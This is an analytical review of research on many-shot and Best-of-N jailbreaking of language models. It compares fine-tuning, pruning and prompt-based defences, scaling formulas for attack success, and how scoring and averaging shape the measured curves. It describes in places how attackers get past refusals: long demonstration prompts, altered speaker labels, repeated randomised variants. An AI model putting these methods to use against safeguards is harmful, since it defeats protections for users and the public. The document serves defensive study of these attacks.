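In Anthropic's summary of the work, Anil and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". They left open whether a different kind of training might do better. A year later, one of them co-wrote *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which reported that it could. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and half of these attacks had altered speaker labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and simple number-sequence tasks, meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

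They tested the model on four sets of questions, two of which came from sources outside the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the answers to the longest prompts were appropriate:

| Questions | Demonstrations | Appropriate before fine-tuning | Appropriate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as training | 48 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful, first new source | 48 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful, second new source | 28 | 79% | 96% |
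| Harmless, with insulting demonstrations | 48 | 4% | 100% |

The training changed the slope as well as the starting point. On three of the four sets, the negative log-likelihood of the bad answers no longer fell as demonstrations accumulated, and even rose slightly. On the fourth, which held harmful questions from the same source as the training data, it kept falling, about half as fast as it did for the original model with altered labels. From this slope, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks on that set would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which would mean the training only postponed failure there.

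Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their use of altered speaker labels in training, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length seems at least as likely an explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on no more than 48. Their test therefore included new questions but no attack longer than those in training. They give the model's context limit as 8,192 tokens, but *PANDAS* lists it as 128,000, so a longer test should be possible.

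The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This weakens the argument that a developer cannot suppress many-shot jailbreaking without harming in-context learning, although the result comes from one task and one small model. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests, but in long ordinary conversations the judges preferred the original model's replies, by 53 percent to about 20 percent.

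In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned models by setting to zero the 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of parameters that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary tasks. In their many-shot test, the harmfulness of the pruned Qwen models' answers barely changed as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 256. The pruned models followed instructions somewhat less well and tended to refuse too often, and fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

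### Adding text to the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt before it reaches the model, instead of changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against attacks with 205 demonstrations on deception, which succeeded 61 percent of the time without a defence. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54 percent, while adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent. They did not measure how much the warning reduced the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

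The position of the added text may explain much of this gap. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that adds a single demonstration, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Without it, many-shot prompts succeeded on 63.5 percent of HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The rate fell to 58.0 percent with the demonstration at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent with it in the middle, and 4.2 percent with it at the end, after the attacker's question. Inserting ten safe examples by the older refusal-example method left the rate at 55.0 percent, close to Anil and colleagues' result for the same approach.

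Measurements in *PANDAS* also fit this pattern. With 64 demonstrations, a reminder about safety rules in the system prompt lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 48 to 42 percent. With 128 demonstrations, the rate was 44 percent with the reminder and 42 percent without it. The test had only 50 requests, so the first difference amounts to three answers and the second to one.

Any theory that simply adds up the evidence in a prompt has trouble explaining such a strong effect of position. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, one refusal should not outweigh dozens of harmful demonstrations, wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues' own formula adds a harmful shift and a safe shift but has no term for position. They argue that refusals produce an especially strong and concentrated signal, but this would not explain why the same refusal has so little effect at the start.

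A simpler explanation may be that text close to the answer has more influence on it. The added demonstration also separates the attacker's question from the reply, so the question might affect the reply less. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because ordinary performance hardly changed. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 78.1 to 77.8, and its rate of refusing harmless requests on one test from 9.0 to 9.2 percent.

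Chen and colleagues also report that the defence held as attacks grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations, with success rates of about 4 percent or less on four models. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because they give 39.5 percent as the undefended success rate for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 demonstrations in one place and with 256 in another. The attacks they used also predate the defence, and an attacker who knew that a fixed refusal would follow their question could try to write a prompt that accounts for it.

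### When more demonstrations stop helping

Anil and colleagues saw no plateau on Claude 2.0 as they added examples, but several studies of smaller models found one. *PANDAS* measures the plain many-shot attack on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Each request got three tries, and a single harmful answer counted as a success.

| Demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
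|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 7.1% | 34.0% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 8.9% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

Qwen's rate rose slowly throughout, and GLM's was already near its highest level at eight demonstrations. Llama's climbed steeply between 8 and 64 demonstrations and then dipped by three percentage points. With 520 requests, a dip that small could easily be chance, although Llama also dipped on HarmBench. These figures are better evidence that the attack levels off than that it eventually weakens. Similarly, in Orgad and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, most of the rise came between 8 and 32 demonstrations, with a plateau after that.

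*PANDAS* offers two explanations. Small models may accept long prompts without using all the text well, and some developers had trained their newer models against long attacks, perhaps with particular numbers of demonstrations. The second explanation would mean that training can change the shape of the curve, contrary to the 2024 finding, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the training data.

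Sometimes an attack's success rate falls because the model has stopped making sense. Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, tested six small open models with demonstrations in Italian. On average, unsafe answers rose from 68 percent with one demonstration to 84 percent with 32, while the negative log-likelihood fell, with clearly smaller drops as demonstrations were added. Only Gemma 2B's rate dropped at 32 demonstrations. When the researchers read its answers, they found nonsense that the automatic judge had classified as safe.

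Kim and colleagues report a more complicated pattern in Llama and Qwen models, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When an instruction to play a particular role came before the demonstrations, success rates peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until success rates rose near the maximum length. The early peak may therefore come more from the role instruction than from the few demonstrations that fit in so short a prompt. Success rates may then have declined because the added text diluted the instruction's influence.

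In one experiment, the same 128,000 tokens were filled with 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations, and the success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt, not the number of demonstrations. Harmless filler had effects of similar size to those of the demonstrations. In most many-shot experiments, each added demonstration also makes the prompt longer, so the effect of number is hard to separate from the effect of length.

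However, prompt length alone cannot explain the effect. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, prompts full of demonstrations about discrimination failed where prompts with varied demonstrations succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding harmless demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate, even though it made the prompt longer.

More examples do not always improve performance on harmless tasks either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models with zero to eight examples, using F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight examples, while Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, and its score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.87 with two examples but fell back to 0.55 with eight. In-context learning could therefore still be the mechanism behind an uneven curve for harmful answers. These results do suggest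 that the smooth power law, which describes an average of log-probabilities, is a poor predictor of how a particular small model will respond to a few more examples.

### Current models

By 2026, many-shot prompts alone seem to have become a weak attack on some large commercial models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, these prompts succeeded on about 10 percent of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without the added defence. An attack that adapts over a conversation succeeded on 89.3 percent of the same requests to GPT-4o. The low many-shot rates still rose with the number of demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached their highest rates, 10.7 and 12.1 percent, with 256 demonstrations, the most the researchers tried.

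Recent developer evaluations provide little information about the shape of the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Its jailbreak section covers two tests, one with a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models and one with attackers that adapt over several turns with a limited number of attempts. Neither test varies the number of demonstrations. In a separate account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI states that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single rate for each model cannot show whether training lowered the exponent or only raised the intercept.

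*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Most successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's replies, while fixed disguises of the request almost never worked. A many-shot prompt is also fixed in advance, but it uses examples rather than disguise, so the result may not carry over.

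Zhang and colleagues' results on GPT-5.4 suggest that the attack should not be dismissed. Their success rate with only twelve demonstrations was more than four times the 10 percent that Chen and colleagues report for the older GPT-4o with 32 demonstrations. The two teams used different demonstrations and requests, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

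## When steady accumulation produces a sudden change

Each added demonstration in a many-shot prompt has less effect than the one before, yet researchers often describe the result as a tipping point or a phase transition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula that accounts for both the diminishing effect and the apparent jump. In this formula, evidence for a new behaviour accumulates at a slowing pace, but the probability of that behaviour still rises quickly over a fairly narrow range of prompt lengths. Whether this rise counts as a threshold depends on the definition used.

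### Steep curves, crossovers and jumps

"Threshold" often means the steep part of a smooth curve. The probability of complying may rise from 10 to 90 percent over a short stretch of prompt, but it passes through every value in between. To show this, a researcher would measure the probability at increasingly short intervals along the steep part. The differences between neighbouring measurements should shrink, and the log-odds should rise through the whole stretch without a jump.

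A crossover is the point where one behaviour becomes more likely than another. For complying and refusing, this is the breaking point. A crossover can be gradual. If the probability of complying rises from 45 to 55 percent over a thousand pages, the answer still flips at the crossover under greedy decoding. Finding a crossover requires comparing the two behaviours directly. In *CBMAS* (2026), a study of interventions on activations, pushing a model along a direction for reassurance moved supportive words above competing words in the ranking of next tokens, while the difference between the underlying scores changed continuously.

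A true discontinuity is a jump that remains however finely one measures. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that in physics this requires an infinite system. Statistical physics derives the properties of a material from a sum of exponentials, one for each possible arrangement of its parts. A finite sum of this kind is always smooth, so a break requires infinitely many terms. The magnetisation of a finite magnet therefore passes continuously through zero as the external field reverses, although in a large magnet the change is so steep that it looks like a jump.

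Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming large, becoming infinite*, argue that physicists can still speak of phase transitions in large finite systems, as "incipient singularities". To support such a claim, a researcher would need to measure systems of several sizes and show that the steep part of the curve keeps narrowing as the systems grow.

No experiment on prompts can show a discontinuity in the strict sense, because demonstrations come in whole numbers. But a single demonstration could still raise the log-odds far more than the ones before and after it, which would be a sudden failure in practice. This jump would be visible on a plot of log-odds, where an ordinary steep rise in probability would not stand out.

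### The belief model

Bigelow and colleagues treat a language model as dividing its probability between two "concepts": a target persona, such as a psychopathic one, and everything else. They call the share that goes to the persona the model's belief in it. The term describes how the model behaves and doesn't require that it holds beliefs as people do. Their formula is

log-odds of the persona = *a m* + *b* + *g N*^*p*.

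Here *b* is the log-odds with no demonstrations, which is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed. *N* is the number of demonstrations, *g* sets how much evidence they provide, and *p* sets how quickly their effect diminishes. The term *a m* covers activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it reads the prompt. *m* is the strength of the steering, and *a* is the model's sensitivity to it.

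The *a m* term is based on the same idea as the refusal direction, and Bigelow and colleagues found their steering vectors in much the same way. If the log-odds depend on how far the activations lie along such a direction, steering by a given amount should raise the log-odds equally whatever the prompt contains. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and demonstrations add evidence.

An ideal Bayesian learner who treated the demonstrations as independent would gain the same amount of evidence from each, so *p* would be 1, as in the simplest version of Wolf and colleagues' mixture theorem. Because Anil and colleagues had found diminishing returns, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the *n*th demonstration adds evidence in proportion to *n*^(−α). The evidence term then grows roughly as *N*^(1−α) over *N* demonstrations, so *p* is 1 − α. The slowdown therefore comes from earlier measurements,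 not from Bayes' rule.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the breaking point:

*N** = (−(*a m* + *b*)/*g*)^(1/*p*).

If *b* is −8, *g* is 1, *p* is 0.5, and there is no steering, the log-odds are √*N* − 8.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer | Probability if *b* is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 16 | −4 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 12% |
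| 100 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 144 | 4 | 98% | 88% |

The behaviour changes fastest at a point where each new demonstration adds little evidence. The first demonstration raises the log-odds by 1, and the 64th raises them by only 0.06. But the 64th adds about 1.6 percentage points to the probability, some 27 times as much as the first, which raises it from 0.03 to 0.09 percent.

Lowering *b* from −8 to −10 raises the breaking point from 64 demonstrations to 100. Steering against the persona has the same effect if it subtracts 2 from the log-odds, and steering towards the persona by the same amount lowers the breaking point to 36. With *p* at 0.5, the breaking point is proportional to the square of *b*, so doubling *b* to −16 would raise it fourfold, to 256. It would only double if each demonstration added the same amount to the log-odds, so diminishing returns make a low starting point more valuable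 to a defender.

They don't make the failure any gentler, though. With *b* at −8, the probability climbs from 10 to 90 percent between about 34 and 104 demonstrations, roughly a threefold increase in length. With *b* at −10, the climb runs from 61 to 149, less than a two-and-a-half-fold increase. When there is no steering, one can rewrite the formula as

log-odds = −*b* × ((*N*/*N**)^*p* − 1).

Relative to the breaking point, the climb therefore gets narrower as *b* falls. At a *b* of −80, it would run from 95 to 106 percent of the breaking point. In the limit, where the model has no initial tendency towards the persona, the curve becomes a vertical step, much as a physical transition becomes a jump in an infinite system. If training lowers *b* without changing *g* or *p*, a tester who doubles the prompt length at each trial would be more likely to see a well-trained model go straight from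 almost no harmful answers to almost all harmful answers.

### How well it fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B by asking each model whether it would say certain statements. The statements came from five sets of 1,000, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of each set and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always answering "yes". The prompts contained 0 to 128 demonstrations of the persona's answers, and the researchers combined each of 25 prompt lengths with each of 29 steering strengths. For every combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, *g* and *p* to the 725 averages for each model and set.

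The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on data not used for fitting was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation for the breaking points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula did as well on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona. It did less well on harmless traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

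The test was easier than it looks from these numbers. In each round, the researchers held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the formula to all the others, at every prompt length up to 128. The formula therefore only had to fill gaps between steering strengths, whereas someone testing a model's safety would want it to predict the effect of long prompts from short ones. Many of the averages were also close to 100 percent, because the models adopted the personas early and kept them. A formula can get a high correlation on such data by separating the low region from the high one, even if it is wrong about the exact values in either.

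Steering and demonstrations also stop combining this neatly when the steering is very strong. Llama's answers then drifted towards half yes and half no, even in prompts with many demonstrations. Another small model, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering.

Bigelow and colleagues call the line between the persona and the default behaviour a phase boundary, but they measured a crossover on a smooth, steep curve. They did not test whether the steep part narrows towards a jump as models or prompts grow, and their formula has no jump at any finite *b*.

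### Reconciling the power law with the S-curve

Anil and colleagues asked models the same kind of personality question but described the results with a power law in negative log-likelihood. On a plot, this looks nothing like a tipping point. For a single yes-or-no question, however, one can convert it directly:

probability of the harmful answer = e^(−NLL).

The probability is almost zero while the negative log-likelihood is large. It climbs as the negative log-likelihood falls past 1 and then levels off, which produces another S-shaped curve, though a lopsided one.

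For comparison, a power law with a floor of zero matches the height and slope of the example's belief-model curve at 64 demonstrations if its exponent is 2.885 and its intercept is about 112,800.

| Demonstrations | Belief model | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| 36 | 12% | 3% |
| 49 | 27% | 22% |
| 64 | 50% | 50% |
| 81 | 73% | 70% |
| 100 | 88% | 83% |
| 144 | 98% | 94% |
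| 256 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

Between about 49 and 81 demonstrations, the belief model and the power law differ by at most five percentage points, so an experiment with a few hundred answers could easily fail to distinguish them. In the tails, their predictions differ by large factors. At 16 demonstrations, the belief model predicts about one harmful answer in 55, while the power law predicts practically none. At 256, the power law predicts more than one refusal in 100 answers, and the belief model about one in 3,000. A positive floor *K* in the power law would widen the gap at 256, because the probability of a harmful answer could then never exceed e^(−*K*).

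The exponent in this comparison is much larger than 0.5 or 0.25, the values used earlier to illustrate the effect of training. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor is far more gradual, and going from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 480 times as many demonstrations. A power law can therefore describe either a threshold effect or a graded failure, depending on its exponent.

Unlike success rates, log-probabilities can distinguish the two accounts. On logarithmic axes, a power law with no floor is a straight line, while the belief model's curve bends downwards. In the example, the curve's slope steepens from about −0.5 at 16 demonstrations to −2.9 at 64 and −6 at 144. Anil and colleagues report that the curves for all five models they tested on the personality questions became straight once the prompts had enough demonstrations, which favours the power law in that range. The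 result also poses a problem for Bigelow and colleagues' derivation, which starts from a power law for how unexpected each new demonstration is but arrives at a formula that does not produce one.

The case for the power law is weaker at the lower end, because it breaks down when there are no demonstrations. Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version that levels off at both ends, which removes this problem but adds a parameter.

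Readers cannot convert Anil and colleagues' published curves into attack success rates, because the curves show log-probabilities averaged over many questions, and an average of logarithms gives great weight to the questions a model resists most. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to one question 90 percent of the time and to a second question once in a million tries. An attacker would succeed about 45 percent of the time overall, but the average negative log-likelihood is about 7, which converts to a probability of about 0.1 percent. Anil and colleagues measured success rates separately, with a classifier that judged whether the model had refused.

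### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to derive the shape of the curve from Bayes' rule, without borrowing a power law. They suppose that a model is uncertain which of several tasks the prompt contains. In the case of two tasks, the one in the demonstrations has a prior probability ρ₊ and gives each demonstration a probability P₊. The other has a prior ρ₋ and gives it a lower probability, P₋. After *n* demonstrations,

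log-odds of the demonstrated task = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + *s n* ln(P₊/P₋),

where *s* is an efficiency that allows a demonstration to count for more or less than one full update. The predicted probability of the next answer is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by these odds. This amounts to the belief model with *p* set to 1, no steering, and an adjustable floor and ceiling.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random processes each generated an equal share of the text, so the true priors were known. They fitted each formula to the first 5 percent of a curve and used it to predict the rest. Bigelow and colleagues' test included no such forecast. The average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law, 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

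The Bayesian law lost its lead when both laws were fitted to only the first 10 percent of each curve. Its error then averaged 0.044, compared with 0.042 for the power law. The artificial text was also designed as a mixture of distinct processes, which is what the Bayesian law assumes.

On seven real chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the formulas fit about equally well. Their average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The formula with the lowest error is one that Arora and colleagues call logistic, but it describes negative log-likelihood against the logarithm of *n*, so it is not the logistic curve of the belief model. They conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. The differences in average error are too small to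 support the inference in their appendix that Anil and colleagues' simplified model must have missed the real mechanism because formulas that level off at both ends fit better.

The law also fitted persona questions much better than harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, its error was between 0.015 and 0.024 on the three persona sets but 0.19 on requests from HarmBench. The HarmBench error was 0.81 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.2 for Gemma 2B, which means that Gemma's typical error was larger than the average probability. The other formulas did about as badly. These errors are large partly because the measure divides by the average probability, which is small when a model rarely complies. The researchers also tracked only the probability of a fixed opening phrase. Even so, a close fit on yes-or-no questions about personality is weak evidence that the law will closely fit requests for dangerous help.

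Arora and colleagues use the fitted parameters to study what refusal training changes. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned model had lower priors for the harmful behaviours, but enough demonstrations still brought those behaviours back. They conclude that the training changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the tasks. This resembles Anil and colleagues' finding that training moves the start of the curve.

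Their own figures show that the prior was not the only thing to change. The efficiency *s* fell by more than half on all three persona sets and more than doubled on the harmful requests, from 0.015 to 0.035. A higher efficiency does not by itself mean that each demonstration became more persuasive, because a demonstration's total effect also depends on P₊ and P₋. In the artificial setting, how much else changed depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, altered more of what the small models had learned about each process than ordinary fine-tuning did, and after enough of it all the formulas fitted worse.

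### Predicting attack success rates

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing these ideas on real jailbreaks. They split their measurements of attack success into two groups, fitted a logistic formula to one, and used it to predict the other. In the formula, the log-odds of a successful attack are a weighted sum of the number of harmful demonstrations, the share of demonstrations that are harmful, the strength of the attack, and the number of categories of harm. The predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

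That is a good result for such a simple formula, and it concerns harmful answers rather than personality questions. But the measured success rates ran only from about 11 to 75 percent, the range where an S-curve and its alternatives look most alike. The fit provides no evidence about a model that complies one time in 10,000, or about how many demonstrations would bring such a model to its breaking point. The two groups also came from the same set of experiments, so the formula was not tested on a new kind of attack.

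The formula gives every harmful demonstration the same weight, but Zhang and colleagues' data seem to contradict this. In one experiment, they spread text demonstrations over several turns of a conversation with Qwen3-VL-8B. The success rate was 23.7 percent with one demonstration, 28.8 with two, 38.2 with four and 47.1 with eight. In log-odds, the second demonstration added about 0.26, the next two about 0.21 each, and the last four about 0.09 each. This pattern looks more like the belief model with *p* below 1, although redundancy between demonstrations could produce the same slowdown.

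### Two concepts and many prompts

Bigelow and colleagues divide all behaviour into a target and "everything else", which works well when the only answers are yes and no. They acknowledge that this division is a limitation. They got a correlation of 0.96 on a task with three labels, in which the model had to learn scrambled meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", but they still scored the scrambled answer against all the others combined. A chat model given a harmful request can refuse, help in part, help fully or produce nonsense, and a single log-odds may not describe all of these.

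Concepts may also be hard to change one at a time. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks how models represent many concepts over the course of a story, and it reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger. If a push towards compliance also changes other things, then "everything else" is not a fixed alternative, and the formula's simple sum may hold only for the prompts used to fit it.

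The curves are also averages. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the mean of 100 prompts at each length, and they note that their formula describes such averages better than the raw data. An average can have a different shape from every individual curve behind it. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, resistance averaged over many prompts follows a power law, while the resistance of any single prompt falls exponentially. A smooth S-curve could likewise come from every prompt gradually becoming more effective or from each one flipping the model abruptly at a different length, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

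## Sharp for one request, gradual across many: averages and repeated attempts

Suppose a model refuses each harmful request until the prompt contains a certain number of demonstrations, then always complies. The threshold is 8 demonstrations for a third of the requests, 64 for another third and 512 for the rest. Each refusal fails abruptly, but the attack success rate averages over the requests, so it rises in steps from 0 to 33, 67 and 100 percent. A tester who measured only at 4, 32, 256 and 2,048 demonstrations would get these four values, which form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. With hundreds of different thresholds, the steps would merge into a smooth curve even if the tester measured at every number of demonstrations.

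In this example, the success rate at *n* demonstrations is the share of requests whose breaking point is *n* or lower. The slope of the curve depends on how much the breaking points vary across requests, not on how abruptly each request fails. To measure abruptness, a tester has to sample many answers to each request at a fixed prompt length. If the rate is 67 percent, two-thirds of the requests might succeed every time and the rest never, or every request might succeed 67 percent of the time.

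Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured this with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. On the model Gemma-2-9B, a separate classifier that screened the requests stopped 95.6 percent of attempts. If every attempt had had the same 4.4 percent chance of success, about 99 of the 100 requests would have got through at least once. Only ten did, so those ten must have succeeded on about 44 percent of their attempts on average. A second defence, in which the model itself checks the request before answering, stopped 99.8 percent of attempts but let 12 requests through at least once, with an average of fewer than two successes each.

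The difference probably arises because the attack sent the same text at every attempt. A classifier with fixed settings gives the same verdict on the same text, so a request either passes every time or fails every time. The model's own check is part of its randomly sampled answer, so its result can change between attempts. The average success rate per attempt was 22 times higher against the classifier, yet fewer requests ever got past it.

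### When the scoring creates the jump

Averaging can make abrupt failures look gradual, but a pass-or-fail score can have the opposite effect. The argument about scoring comes from a dispute over "emergent abilities", skills such as multi-digit arithmetic that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. The usual arithmetic score gave credit only when every digit was right. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same family of models improved smoothly with size.

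The same argument applies to jailbreaks. Suppose an answer counts as harmful only if it contains all ten necessary details, and the model supplies each one independently with probability *q*. The success rate is then *q*^10. If stronger prompts raise *q* from 50 to 70 percent, the success rate rises only from 0.1 to 2.8 percent, and a tester might conclude that the model still resists the prompts. If *q* then rises from 70 to 90 percent, the success rate reaches 35 percent. A judge who counted details would find two more on average after each increase.

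Many automatic judges apply a similar cutoff. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to grade answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts answers graded 0.75 or higher as harmful. If a prompt moved every answer from 0 to 0.5, the measured success rate would not change.

The 2023 argument drew two main replies. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", answered that some tasks are all or nothing, since a person who asks for a sum has no use for a nearly correct answer. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance level until a model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain value. This happened with continuous scores too, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot account for every jump. Wei's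 point also applies to jailbreaks, because half of a dangerous set of instructions may be useless. A pass-or-fail score can then measure harm reasonably well but be a poor guide to how the model changes as prompts get stronger.

### Repeated attempts on one request

An attacker does not have to accept the first answer. Asking again differs from lengthening the prompt, because it leaves the log-odds of complying where they were and only gives the attacker more draws. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

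1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. Each attempt multiplies the chance that the model has refused every time by 0.99, so that chance shrinks exponentially.

Angell and colleagues showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74.0 percent of them drew at least one harmful answer in the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the two rates were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy rate as the Llama model but reached only 63.9 percent with repeated sampling.

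Some of this rise may come from the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate over many answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of 50 plain requests. The measured success rate was 100 percent using a check for refusal phrases, 50 percent using a stricter automatic judge, and about 42 percent using an informal reading by hand.

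Over repeated attempts, a set of requests behaves differently from a single request because the easy ones succeed first, leaving the hard ones. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 10 percent of attempts and the other half on 0.1 percent, so the average success rate for one attempt is 5.05 percent. The last column below shows what would happen if every request had that average rate.

| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | Average | If all requests were alike |
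|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

If all the requests were alike, nearly all would have failed by the hundredth attempt. In the mixed set, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the failure rate by only 22 percentage points. Failure is still exponential for each request, and only the average slows down. Beyond 1,000 attempts, only the hard half remains, and the average becomes exponential again.

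### Where the power law comes from

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with small random typographical changes each time, until the model gave a harmful answer. People then checked the answers that the automatic judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once with the request unaltered, to 41 percent within 100 variants and to 78 percent within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89 percent within 10,000.

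For many models, the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts:

−ln(success rate) = *a k*^(−*b*).

Once the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the share of requests the model still refuses. At a success rate of 90 percent, for example, the left side is 0.105 and the share still refused is 0.10. The two differ more at lower success rates, so a power law in one is not exactly a power law in the other.

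This power law is over the number of separate attempts, whereas the one that Anil and colleagues found is over the number of demonstrations in a single prompt, and the two have different explanations. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed that the resistance of individual requests falls exponentially. The average falls much more slowly, as a power law, because some requests have very low success rates.

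After *k* attempts at each request, most requests with a success rate well above 1/*k* have succeeded at least once, and most with a rate well below 1/*k* have not. The share that has never succeeded is therefore roughly the share with a success rate below 1/*k*. If the share of requests with a success rate below *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, then the share that has never succeeded is proportional to *k*^(−*b*). With *b* at 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves that share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a tail of this shape near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary.

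This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N experiments, failing faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded at least once within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

The shape of the tail can be used to forecast how often an attacker would succeed with many more attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 text attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though their forecasts tended to be too low for the models that failed most. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the power law follows exactly for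 large *k*. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

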